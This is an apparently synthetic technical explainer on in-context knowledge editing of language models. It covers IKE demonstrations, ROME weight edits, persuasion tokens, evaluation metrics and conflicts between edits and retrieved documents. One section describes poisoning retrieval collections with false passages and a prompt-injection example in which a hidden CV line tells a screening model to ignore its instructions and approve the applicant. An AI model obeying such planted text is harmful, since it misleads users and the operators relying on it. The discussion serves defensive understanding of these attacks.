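# In-context knowledge editing and contradicting retrieved documents

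## Stored facts, edits in the prompt and retrieved documents

In-context knowledge editing changes a large language model's answer about a single fact without changing its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Someone writes a new version of the fact into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, and the model answers from that text instead of from memory. Many systems also search a document collection for each question and add the passages they find to the same prompt. Such a passage may contradict the edit, and the model then has to produce a single answer from conflicting text. The passage may be old, an attacker may have planted it, or the edit itself may be false.

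### Stored facts

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is in the city of, Paris). In *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026) write p(s, r) for a prompt that puts the subject and relation into words, such as "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" If the model's most probable answer is Paris, and nothing else in the prompt concerns the tower's location, the model has a stored fact, also called parametric knowledge. An edit succeeds when the most probable answer changes from o to a new object, o′.

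Because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, asked a model each question ten times and counted the fact as known only if the correct answer came up most often. The share of correct responses clustered at 1 for known facts and leaned towards 0 for the rest, with little in between.

That definition is based on behaviour, but there is also evidence about where in the network a fact is stored. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements in three ways: normally, with noise added to the subject's name so that the model lost the answer, and with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single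 state, in a middle layer at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect ran through the feed-forward modules, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time, and the researchers concluded that these modules work roughly like a lookup table from a subject to its properties. As Feng and colleagues note, later studies have disputed how far a fact can be traced to one place. The lookup also seems to work in only one direction, since Meng and colleagues needed one edit for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and another for the same sentence reversed.

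### Changing one fact

Stored facts go out of date, and retraining is slow and expensive. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, point out that training a large model takes months, during which facts change, and that most users never train a model and have to adapt somebody else's. The outdated facts can be mundane. Feng and colleagues, for example, test models on changes of prime minister and on programming functions that newer versions of a library have dropped. Training text also contains errors.

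Operators, the companies and people who run products built on a model, already put current facts into prompts. Anthropic's *System Prompts* explains that the company's Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, a standing text that supplies up-to-date information such as the date. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for about three weeks because of US export controls, and the Claude models it had already trained had no information about this from their training. Anthropic wrote a notice about the suspension for the system prompt, remarking that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The programmer Simon Willison quoted the notice from Claude Opus 5's system prompt and described its purpose as stopping the model from giving wrong answers about the suspension. The notice adds a fact the model lacked, whereas an edit replaces one it had, but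 the technique is the same.

A weight edit changes a model's parameters to alter one fact. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, treats one weight matrix W as a memory that maps a key vector k\* (the subject) to a value vector v\* (what the model recalls about it). It replaces W with Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C summarises the keys of other subjects and Λ is proportional to the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The new matrix satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* exactly and disturbs other associations as little as possible. The model then gives the new answer without any editing text in the prompt. An in-context edit leaves W unchanged and places editing text e before the question p(s, r), so the input becomes e ⊕ p(s, r), where ⊕ joins two texts end to end. The change lasts only as long as e is in the prompt. However, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable,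 and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that in-context editing needs no training and works on models whose weights the operator cannot access.

Weight edits can also do damage as they accumulate. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that repeated edits changed how much a model relied on an outside document, even for unedited facts. After 1,000 sequential edits with the AlphaEdit method, Qwen2.5-7B did no better than chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. An in-context edit cannot cause such lasting damage, because deleting the text restores the model's original behavior.

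The simplest in-context edit, the bare edit, states only the new fact. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses this form and calls it ICE. The 2023 method IKE adds demonstrations of when to apply the new fact and when to ignore it.

### Retrieval and poisoned passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a document collection for passages that match the question and inserts the best matches into the prompt before the model answers. An operator can update such a system by replacing a document instead of retraining the model.

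Wang and colleagues distinguish in-context editing from RAG, which looks similar, by its aim. RAG supplements what the model knows, while an edit should overwrite one fact and leave neighbouring facts unchanged. To test whether the difference matters, they used a retriever that other researchers had trained for ordinary question answering to choose the prompt text for a set of edits. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct then gave the new answer in 83.0% of cases but still answered correctly about neighbouring facts in only 8.0%. With a retriever that Wang and colleagues had trained for editing, the figures were 96.0% and 60.0%. The comparison was uneven, since nobody had adapted the first retriever to the task. Still, the retrievers differ in which texts they select, and both supply those texts to the model through the prompt.

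Anyone who can add text to the collection can try to steer the model's answers. A poisoned passage is a document that an attacker plants so that the search step retrieves it for a chosen question and the model then gives a false answer. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a related attack, prompt injection, in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. That attack depends on the model following the hidden instruction. A poisoned passage need not contain an instruction, because a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin, is enough if the model accepts it.

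### One question with three answers

Suppose a user asks "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" The model's stored answer is Paris, but the prompt contains an in-context edit, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", and a retrieved passage that places the tower in Berlin. This creates two knowledge conflicts, one between the stored fact and the prompt and another between two texts within the prompt. (Some researchers, including Feng and colleagues, use the term "knowledge conflict" only for the first kind.) Paris comes from memory, Rome from the edit and Berlin from the passage, so the answer shows which source the model used.

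The Rome edit is a fairly standard example. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) shows it to human raters as a sample new fact, and Feng and colleagues cite it as typical of the field's test data. The edit is deliberately false because a model might already have a true answer in its weights, and the edit would then appear to succeed without changing anything. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false edits, partly because earlier benchmarks often tested changes that the model already rated as likely.

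False edits bring the starting score much closer to zero, though not all the way, as the baselines of Youssef and colleagues show. On CounterFact, their four unedited models ranked the false object above the true one in 7.5% to 17.1% of cases. On zsRE, an older set of question-and-answer pairs, unedited models scored between 27% and 42% on the target answers, even though the zsRE test is stricter because the model must produce the answer outright.

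The drawback of testing with false edits is that most real edits are true updates, which a model may treat differently from an absurd claim, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. Kortukov and colleagues looked for questions that models answered wrongly from memory, then supplied a real document with the right answer. In one case, a model answered that the inventor Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the document had the correct answer, cholera. Across six datasets, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in only 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, although it switched to a different wrong answer in about a fifth of cases. Longpre and colleagues (2021) had earlier used false documents and found that models kept the stored answer in up to 20% of cases on one of those datasets and up to 75% on another. They tested older models, so the studies differ in more than whether the documents were true. It also seems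 likely that a wrong answer is easier to override than the location of the Eiffel Tower, which must appear thousands of times in a model's training text. Results on false edits may therefore overstate how often a model would keep its stored answer when an operator supplies a genuine correction.

### Who is telling the truth

In the Eiffel Tower example the edit and the passage are both false, which suits an experiment but leaves no right answer in the prompt. In practice it matters a great deal which text is true. The cases that matter most are these:

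| Arrangement | The edit | The retrieved document | The stored fact | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True edit against a poisoned passage | A current fact from the operator | A falsehood from an attacker | Usually out of date | The edit |
| Malicious edit against true documents | A falsehood from an attacker | Correct | Usually correct | The documents |
| True edit against an honest but outdated document | A current fact from the operator | Correct when its author wrote it | Often the same as the document | The edit |

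No fixed rule handles all of these cases. A model that always follows the edit gets the first and third right but lets the attacker succeed in the second. A model that always follows the documents gets the second right but the first and third wrong.

Malicious edits are a realistic worry because anyone who can write into the prompt can make one. Youssef and colleagues, who found a way to shorten editing prompts, warn that their work could make prompt injection easier.

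A retrieved document can contradict an edit simply because it is out of date, without any attacker involved. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built from Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, mixes passages from different dates, many of them real Wikipedia revisions and each true at its date. The paper cites earlier findings that old documents in a collection distract models from current information, and that several versions of one fact in a prompt mislead them. Errors from outdated documents are also the hardest to diagnose, because the model's memory may hold the same outdated fact. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model whose memory still had Rishi Sunak as British prime minister after Keir Starmer had replaced him. If the prompt contains an article from 2023 next to a correct edit, the answer "Sunak" could come from the article, from memory, or from both.

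### Two texts in one prompt

An operator can easily tell a correction they wrote from a passage that a search engine found, but the model receives both as text. If e is the edit and d is the document, the model's input is e ⊕ d ⊕ p(s, r), or the same pieces in another order, and it computes the probability of each possible next token from the whole string. David C writes that a database engine keeps instructions and data apart by design, whereas for a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to give some parts of the prompt priority, or put tags around outside material, and he accepts that these measures make attacks harder. But he sees them as trying to overlay a distinction that the technology doesn't have, and thinks they may never stop attacks completely.

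His argument is about commands hidden in data, but facts pose a slightly more fundamental problem. Even a perfect barrier against following instructions in retrieved text would still let a model base its answers on the text's claims, which is what RAG is designed to do.

The remaining differences between an edit and a retrieved passage are wording, position, labels and author. An edit is often one flat sentence, while a passage may be a paragraph with names and dates that make it sound researched. Either can come first or be closer to the question. Labels include the tags around a document and the system prompt's special place at the start of the conversation. The author matters most to the operator, but the model can infer it only from the other three. If an attacker's passage had the same words, position and label as an operator's edit, the model would receive identical inputs and answer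 them the same way. Labels help only to the extent that an attacker can't copy them. Anthropic tells Claude to be cautious about tagged text in a user's message because a user can write tags that claim to come from Anthropic.

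## The 2023 experiment that edited facts with demonstrations

Stating an edited fact on its own doesn't show a model which other answers should change. After reading "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", a model should also change its answer to "Where do tourists go to see the Eiffel Tower?", but not its answer about the Louvre. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, tried to convey this with worked examples, or demonstrations. They relied on in-context learning, the tendency of language models to continue a pattern of solved examples in the prompt without any training.

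Zheng and colleagues posted the paper in May 2023 and named the method IKE, for in-context knowledge editing. The paper's main models date from 2019 to 2022, so its scores are outdated, but researchers have continued to use the method. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reran it on Llama 2 7B, and Wang and colleagues still used it to define in-context editing in 2026.

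### Earlier prompts with demonstrations

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, had already put demonstrations into an editing prompt. They picked one fact for each of the 34 relations in CounterFact, the collection of false edits, and wrote a prompt that described the new fact and told the model not to change unrelated facts. With GPT-3's help, they added examples of questions the edit should and shouldn't affect, each with an explanation.

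Snell and colleagues gave this prompt to TK-Instruct, a model with 11 billion parameters. The model then favoured the new answer on 73% of reworded questions, up from 34% without the prompt, but its success on neighbouring facts fell from 80% to 58%. With the same prompt, GPT-3 scored 65% on reworded questions and 75% on neighbouring facts. Snell and colleagues' aim was to edit the model's weights, so they then trained TK-Instruct to give the same answers without the prompt, a technique called context distillation. The trained model scored 79% on reworded questions and 48% on neighbouring facts.

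Zheng and colleagues credit *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) with the first attempt to update knowledge through in-context learning. Its prompts mixed ordinary questions and answers with examples where an update changed the answer and examples where an irrelevant update left it unchanged. GPT-3 switched to the new answer about 85% of the time when the examples contained false updates. IKE uses much the same kinds of example, but Zheng and colleagues added a fixed way of choosing them, a comparison with weight edits, and measurements of side effects.

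### How the prompt works

Each demonstration consists of a new fact, a question or unfinished sentence, and the answer the model should give. A *copy* demonstration repeats the new fact, an *update* demonstration applies it to a rewording, and a *retain* demonstration asks about something else and gives the original answer. The demonstrations come first, followed by the actual edit and then the question. A short version for the Eiffel Tower, with one demonstration of each kind, might look like this (the labels on the left are not part of the prompt):

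| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Copy | New Fact: The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of Madrid. Prompt: The Brandenburg Gate is in the city of Madrid. |
| Update | New Fact: Big Ben is in the city of Cairo. Prompt: To see Big Ben, tourists travel to Cairo. |
| Retain | New Fact: Notre-Dame is in the city of Vienna. Prompt: The Arc de Triomphe is in the city of Paris. |
| Edit and question | New Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the city of Rome. Prompt: The Eiffel Tower is in the city of |

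The model should continue the last line with "Rome". None of the demonstrations mentions the Eiffel Tower, because they are meant to show how to treat any new fact.

The real prompts were much longer. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete one, which changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. It puts 32 demonstrations about other people's mother tongues before the edit. Of these, 4 are copy, 12 are update and 16 are retain, which is the 1:3:4 ratio Zheng and colleagues chose. In a sample of such edits, the average input grew from about 8 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 877.

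The new facts in the demonstrations are false, like the edit itself. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023), published two months before IKE, gives a reason to prefer false facts. When a text contradicted what a model had memorised, demonstrations with false facts made the model follow the text more often. Demonstrations with true facts helped little, and in reading comprehension they sometimes made the results worse. A plausible explanation is that the answer in a true example could come from either memory or the text, so the example doesn't indicate which one the model should use.

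CounterFact made such demonstrations easy to produce. Meng and colleagues built it from sentence templates for relations, such as "{} plays the sport of", which work for any suitable subject. Each record also has rewordings and neighbouring facts, so Zheng and colleagues could turn existing records into all three kinds of demonstration. They chose the records using a sentence encoder, a small model that converts text into a vector. They encoded each record's question with its old and new answers, then took the 32 records closest to the edit by cosine similarity. They put the most similar last, next to the edit, and spread the three kinds as evenly as they could through the prompt.

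The editing text e consists of the 32 demonstrations, c₁ to c₃₂, followed by the new fact f, so e = c₁ ⊕ … ⊕ c₃₂ ⊕ f. For a question x about the edited fact, the probability of the new answer o′, written P(o′ | e ⊕ x), should be as high as possible. For any other question, the probabilities of the answers should stay close to what they were without e.

### The comparison with weight edits

Zheng and colleagues used the first 2,000 CounterFact records as test cases and drew the demonstrations from the rest. Most of the tests used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The researchers compared IKE with a bare edit and three weight-editing methods: ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact; MEND, which uses a trained helper network to turn a fine-tuning step into a more limited change; and ROME.

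Edit success was the share of cases in which the model gave the new object o′ a higher probability than the old object o on the original prompt. Paraphrase success was the same measure on reworded prompts. Neighbour success was the share of questions about other subjects, whose correct answer is o, on which the model still gave o a higher probability than o′. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low value reduces sharply.

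| Model and method | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Neighbour success (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 28.7 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| GPT-J, bare edit | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 89.6 |
| OPT-175B, bare edit | 99.6 | 94.1 | 32.3 | 58.1 |
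| OPT-175B, IKE | 100 | 98.8 | 85.1 | 94.1 |

The bare edit was enough to change the answer, but the new answer spread to neighbouring facts, so that "Rome" would become the likelier answer for other Paris landmarks too. On GPT-J, the demonstrations doubled neighbour success and brought IKE close to ROME without changing the weights. Zheng and colleagues did not run ROME on OPT-175B because they judged that it would take too much compute, so on that model IKE was shown to beat only the bare edit.

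Edit success near 100% is less impressive than it looks, because an edit counted as successful whenever GPT-J gave the new, false object more probability than the true one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. GPT-J also seems to have learned many of these facts poorly, so an edit often had to shift the probabilities only slightly. Before editing, the true object was on average only 7.4 percentage points more probable than the false one.

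The paper also claims a gain of about 30 points over ROME in specificity, although ROME's neighbour success was slightly higher. The claim refers to a different measure, the average gap in probability between the old and new objects on neighbour questions. This gap was 7.4 points in the unedited model, 5.0 with ROME and 35.2 with IKE. An edit that left neighbouring facts alone would have kept the gap at 7.4, so ROME came closer to specificity as the paper defines it. IKE made the model far more confident of the right neighbour answers than it had been before editing.

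The prompt probably supplied some of those answers. In the Darrieux prompt, 12 of the 16 retain demonstrations end in "French", which is also the right answer to the neighbour questions for that edit. Two of them give French as Montesquieu's native language, and Zheng and colleagues list that question among the neighbour tests for Darrieux, so the model could copy the answer. We can't tell from one prompt how common this was, but it is likely to recur because the selection method favours records that share the edited fact's original answer. IKE's neighbour success should therefore be treated as an upper estimate of how well it protects facts the prompt doesn't mention.

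Results generally improved with model size across the five main models. Paraphrase success rose from 85.1% on GPT-2 XL, the smallest, to 98.8% on OPT-175B, and neighbour success rose from 72.0% to 85.1%. Part of the difference is probably because GPT-2 XL had room for only 16 demonstrations, since GPT-J lost about three and a half points on each measure when it was limited to 16.

### What each kind of demonstration contributed

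Zheng and colleagues removed or changed one part of the prompt at a time on GPT-J to find out which parts mattered. Edit success stayed at 99.6% or higher throughout, so the differences are all in the other two measures.

| Prompt | Paraphrase success (%) | Neighbour success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full IKE, 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Without copy | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| Without update | 73.8 | 83.4 |
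| Without retain | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| Randomly chosen records | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| Random order | 95.4 | 75.1 |
| 4 demonstrations | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| No demonstrations (bare edit) | 91.0 | 37.9 |

Retain demonstrations mattered most. Without them, neighbour success fell to 11.5%, below the 37.9% of the bare edit, which had no demonstrations. Every remaining example gave the new object as the answer, and the model presumably continued the pattern on questions where that answer was wrong.

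Update demonstrations had the opposite effect. Without them, the model applied the edit to far fewer rewordings, while neighbour success rose to the level of the unedited model. Copy demonstrations made little difference, presumably because models can already repeat a sentence from the prompt without examples. Even with all three kinds present, four demonstrations gave lower paraphrase success than none. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to the model starting to distinguish questions the edit should affect from those it shouldn't, which it did better with more demonstrations.

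Choosing records at random lowered neighbour success by 32 points. The model may learn the task better from relevant examples, but random records would also contain fewer of the answers to the neighbour questions, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The order of the demonstrations hardly mattered.

### Over-editing and forgetting

The neighbour test keeps the relation and changes the subject, but an edit can also affect other facts about the same subject. After the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, "Rome" might become more likely as a completion of "The architect of the Eiffel Tower was born in". To measure this, Zheng and colleagues divided the probability of the new object under the edited relation by its average probability under similar but unrelated relations. A low ratio means that the model has started to give the new object regardless of what is asked about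 the subject.

The ratio was below 1.1 in 24.1% of cases with ROME, 19.5% with fine-tuning, 1.7% with IKE and 1.0% with the bare edit. The bare edit also had the best average ratio, 2.3 against IKE's 2.1. So editing through the prompt avoided most of this over-editing, but the demonstrations didn't help. A likely reason is that they don't show the model how to treat a different question about the same person. In the Darrieux prompt, all 32 demonstrations are about mother tongues.

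Zheng and colleagues counted an original fact as forgotten if its probability fell by more than half after the edit. By this measure, ROME caused forgetting in 99.3% of cases, fine-tuning in 94.1%, the bare edit in 64.1% and IKE in 50.5%. "Forgotten" is a little misleading for edits in the prompt, since deleting the text brings the old fact back. Forgetting is also what an operator wants when correcting an error, but an edit that names a new president shouldn't erase who held the office before.

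For that second case, they took 2,067 dated facts about sports teams, employers and positions held, and added successive versions in order. For example, Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots in 2019 and the Tampa Bay Buccaneers in 2020. After adding the last version, they asked about the oldest. The oldest answer kept 88.0% of the probability it had when first added with IKE, and 0.08% with ROME. The gap is not very surprising, since IKE left every dated fact in the prompt for the model to read, while ROME overwrote each version with the next.

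### Other methods with similar names

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, describe a method that sounds like IKE but trains the weights. They put a text c that states the new fact before a question q and compare the model's outputs with and without it. Training then minimises

L = L_FT + λ · KL( p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q) ).

L_FT is the usual fine-tuning loss, which pushes the model towards the new answer. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and λ sets its weight. When training works, the model answers the same way with or without c in the prompt, so the operator can leave c out. The method is therefore a weight edit, closely related to context distillation. The main difference is that Snell and colleagues held the prompted model fixed as a target, whereas Qi and colleagues update the target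 along with the weights.

They abbreviate their method to ICE. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* uses the same abbreviation for a bare edit, following a 2024 paper by Cohen and colleagues, so two papers can report "ICE" results for methods that have almost nothing in common. "IKE" is ambiguous too, because some researchers use it for in-context editing in general. The safest way to identify a paper's method is to check whether it changes any weights, and then whether its prompt contains demonstrations.

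### Limits of the design

Qi and colleagues object that keeping every edit in the prompt requires a lot of computation as edits accumulate, and may produce contradictions. IKE requires even more computation than bare edits would, because it adds 32 demonstrations for each fact. Youssef and colleagues later trained special tokens to replace these demonstrations.

Someone also has to find or write those demonstrations. In their work on reversing edits, Youssef and colleagues used only CounterFact for their main tests because IKE needs examples with the same relation as the edit, which are hard to identify in other datasets. When they tried MQuAKE, a dataset of questions that need several facts, they had to use prompts without demonstrations. Poorly matched examples can also make an edit fail. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an IKE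 edit that failed on both the original question and a rewording, probably because the retain demonstrations mixed questions about languages with ones about places. The edit worked when they included only questions about places.

The demonstrations and test questions in the main experiment also gave each new fact in a single sentence. In a small trial of 100 cases, Zheng and colleagues replaced that sentence with longer text from Wikipedia in which they had swapped the old object for the new one. IKE succeeded on 75% of the original questions, compared with 100% in the main experiment, and a prompt with the altered text alone succeeded on 65%. Neighbour success was 73% with IKE and 64% with the altered text alone. This trial is the part of the paper closest to a retrieved document. It suggests that GPT-J adopted a false claim less reliably from a longer text than from a single sentence, though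 100 cases on one model is weak evidence.

A prompt can hold only a limited number of edits, so for larger collections Zheng and colleagues suggest storing the edits outside the model and searching for the relevant one, along with its demonstrations, when a question arrives. If no stored edit applies, the model answers without any. This setup is very close to retrieval-augmented generation, with the corrections as the document collection.

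## Scores across models and datasets, and why they disagree

Zheng and colleagues found that IKE succeeded on every edit in their main GPT-J test, which used CounterFact. Later papers reported edit success of 30%, 64% and 99.8% for IKE on zsRE, an older set of question-and-answer pairs. Much of that spread comes from what each paper counted as a success and how it built the prompt.

### What the two datasets measure

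Youssef and colleagues write the three CounterFact scores from the IKE experiment as formulas, following Meng and colleagues. As before, e is the editing text, o the true object and o′ the new one, while p′ stands for a reworded question and s̄ for a neighbouring subject. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and n is the number of edits:

Edit success: ES = (1/n) Σ 1[ P(o′ | e ⊕ p(s, r)) > P(o | e ⊕ p(s, r)) ]

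Paraphrase success: PS = (1/n) Σ 1[ P(o′ | e ⊕ p′(s, r)) > P(o | e ⊕ p′(s, r)) ]

Neighbour success: NS = (1/n) Σ 1[ P(o | e ⊕ p(s̄, r)) > P(o′ | e ⊕ p(s̄, r)) ]

Overall score: S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS)

On zsRE the target should be the model's most probable answer, but scoring is often more lenient. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) explains that the usual rule checks the answer token by token, so a model that gets three of four tokens right scores 0.75. Evaluators also often use teacher forcing, giving the model the correct earlier tokens before it predicts the next one. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The target is "John Russell Hind", but the unedited model answers "Aubert". With teacher forcing, a model that would still answer "Aubert"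 can earn credit for "Hind" because it has just been given "John Russell".

The two datasets also test side effects differently, because CounterFact's neighbour questions are much closer to the edit than zsRE's unrelated questions. In one zsRE record that Gu and colleagues show, the edit concerns the fictional universe Superman belongs to, and the unrelated question asks who holds baseball's home run record, an answer the edit is unlikely to change. With Qwen2.5-7B, a bare edit lowered neighbour success on CounterFact from 85.5% to 36.7%, while accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions rose slightly, from 39.5% to 44.2%. zsRE is therefore a poor test of the problem that IKE's retain demonstrations are meant to solve.

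### Persuasion tokens

Youssef and colleagues wanted the effect of IKE's 32 demonstrations without the long prompt. They put the new fact between two kinds of special token, BEGIN_EDIT and END_EDIT, which they call persuasion tokens. Training changes only the embeddings of these tokens, the vectors that represent them inside the model, and leaves the model's existing weights alone. It minimises

L = KL( P_PT ‖ P_IKE ),

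where P_PT is the model's distribution over possible answers when it reads the short prompt, and P_IKE is its distribution when it reads the full IKE prompt. The tokens therefore learn to imitate the demonstrations. Training on the edited question alone wouldn't teach them when to leave an answer unchanged, so each batch also included other pairs:

| Short prompt with persuasion tokens | What the output should match |
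|---|---|
| The edit, then the original question | The IKE prompt with that question |
| The edit, then a rewording | The IKE prompt with that rewording |
| The edit, then a neighbour question | The neighbour question alone |
| The edit, then 5 or 10 other edits, then the question | The IKE prompt with the question |
| The tokens without any edit, then a question | The question alone |

For neighbour questions, the target is the unedited model, so the tokens can do better there than the IKE prompt they imitate.

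The researchers used the same 2,000 CounterFact records as Zheng and colleagues, with 800 for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They tried between one and ten tokens on each side of the edit. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | NS, unedited | NS, bare edit | NS, IKE | NS, tokens | S, bare edit | S, IKE | S, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 82.7 | 53.4 | 76.5 | 81.3 | 74.0 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
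| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5 | 36.7 | 73.8 | 84.0 | 62.1 | 89.1 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.4 | 49.4 | 84.4 | 88.6 | 72.4 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.8 | 38.6 | 81.7 | 85.8 | 63.9 | 92.8 | 94.7 |

Qwen2.5-7B is a good case for working through the harmonic mean. The bare edit scored 99.80 for edit success, 90.40 for paraphrase success and 36.70 for neighbour success:

S = 3 / (1/99.80 + 1/90.40 + 1/36.70) = 62.07

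An ordinary average would be 75.6. IKE scored 100, 98.75 and 73.79:

S = 3 / (1/100 + 1/98.75 + 1/73.79) = 89.08

The demonstrations therefore added 27 points. Giving the bare edit IKE's neighbour success alone would raise its score to 86.6, about nine tenths of the gain, while giving it IKE's paraphrase success alone would raise it to 63.3. So the demonstrations mainly protect neighbouring facts, as Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-J. The pattern is the same in the other three models, where IKE raised neighbour success by 23 to 43 points over the bare edit and paraphrase success by no more than 10.

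Persuasion tokens protected neighbouring facts even better, coming within about two points of the unedited models. The published scores are slightly too high because they combine the best value of each measure across different numbers of tokens, but this raises the overall score on this test by at most 0.2 points.

Youssef and colleagues had no IKE prompts for zsRE, so they compared the tokens with a bare edit on the dataset's 19,086 test questions. The bare edit produced the new answer in 93.4% to 98.7% of cases, depending on the model, and the tokens raised this to between 97.3% and nearly 100%.

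### Other edits in the prompt, and the cost of training

Youssef and colleagues tested whether an operator could put many corrections in one prompt by placing up to 100 other edits between the relevant edit and the question. On the Llama and Qwen models, edit success stayed at 100% and paraphrase success at 98.8% or higher. Neighbour success fell from 90.2% to 74.8% on Llama 3, from 84.6% to 75.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.2% to 72.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. Training with other edits in the prompt helped. When the researchers left them out of Llama 3's training, 100 extra edits reduced edit success to 91.9% and paraphrase success to 80.3%.

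For GPT-J, the paper gives an overall score of 92.4 with 100 extra edits, almost the same as without them. No single version of the tokens achieved that score, which combines edit success from the version with one token on each side and neighbour success from the version with three. The best score from any single version was 87.3. With three tokens, edits worked only 17.5% of the time, about as often as the unedited model prefers the new answer. A likely cause is GPT-J's input limit of 2,048 tokens. With extra markers around 100 edits, the prompt would exceed that limit, and if the software then cut off the start of the prompt, the relevant edit would be lost.

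The tokens make prompts much shorter and answers faster. On Qwen2.5-7B, with ten tokens on each side, prompts averaged 58 tokens compared with 959 for IKE, and each answer took 0.03 seconds instead of 0.17. Training took about 15 hours and 28 minutes on one graphics processor, so the method saves time overall only after roughly 398,000 answers. The tokens also require access to the model's embeddings, which an operator who rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

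### Choosing demonstrations by reinforcement learning

Two other methods keep IKE's demonstrations but train a small retriever to choose them. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different choices and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. The language model stays fixed, and its answers determine the reward.

*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (DR-IKE) chooses the copy and update demonstrations by similarity, as IKE does, and trains a retriever to rank only the retain demonstrations. The retriever scores each candidate, converts the scores into probabilities and adds candidates to the prompt one at a time. After each addition the language model answers the edited question, and the retriever receives a reward r of +1 if the answer is the new object or −1 if it isn't. Training minimises −Σ r log π(a), where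 π(a) is the probability the retriever gave to candidate a. This makes choices that preceded a correct answer more likely. Candidates must also exceed a threshold, which rises whenever an added demonstration turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

On Llama 3.1 8B, DR-IKE used about three retain demonstrations per edit instead of IKE's 16. Edit success on CounterFact rose from 76% to 89% and paraphrase success from 67% to 81%, but neighbour success fell from 76% to 66%. This drop is expected because the reward depends only on the edited question, so training does not favour keeping demonstrations that protect other facts. Ranking the retain demonstrations and keeping the better half gave 86% edit success, 71% paraphrase success and 78% neighbour success, so most of the gain in edit success was possible without harming neighbouring facts.

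Wang and colleagues designed MO-IKE to fix this. Their retriever chooses all three kinds of demonstration and their order, and decides when to stop. The reward for a finished prompt is

r = 1[edit succeeds] − λ₁ · 1[rewording fails] − λ₂ · 1[neighbour fails].

With both λ weights at 1, as in the main experiments, r ranges from 1 when everything works to −2 when nothing does. For each edit the retriever builds eight prompts, and training makes the choices in those with above-average rewards more likely. This procedure is called group relative policy optimisation. Wang and colleagues compared the methods on 300 CounterFact cases with Llama 3.2 3B:

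| Method | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Neighbour success (%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 63.9 |
| DR-IKE | 85.0 | 77.0 | 34.7 | 54.9 |
| MO-IKE | 92.0 | 79.0 | 57.7 | 73.5 |

The penalties explain only part of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed both, neighbour success was still 50.0%, well above DR-IKE's 34.7%. Choosing every demonstration and its position probably accounts for much of the rest.

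### Leaving the edit out when it isn't needed

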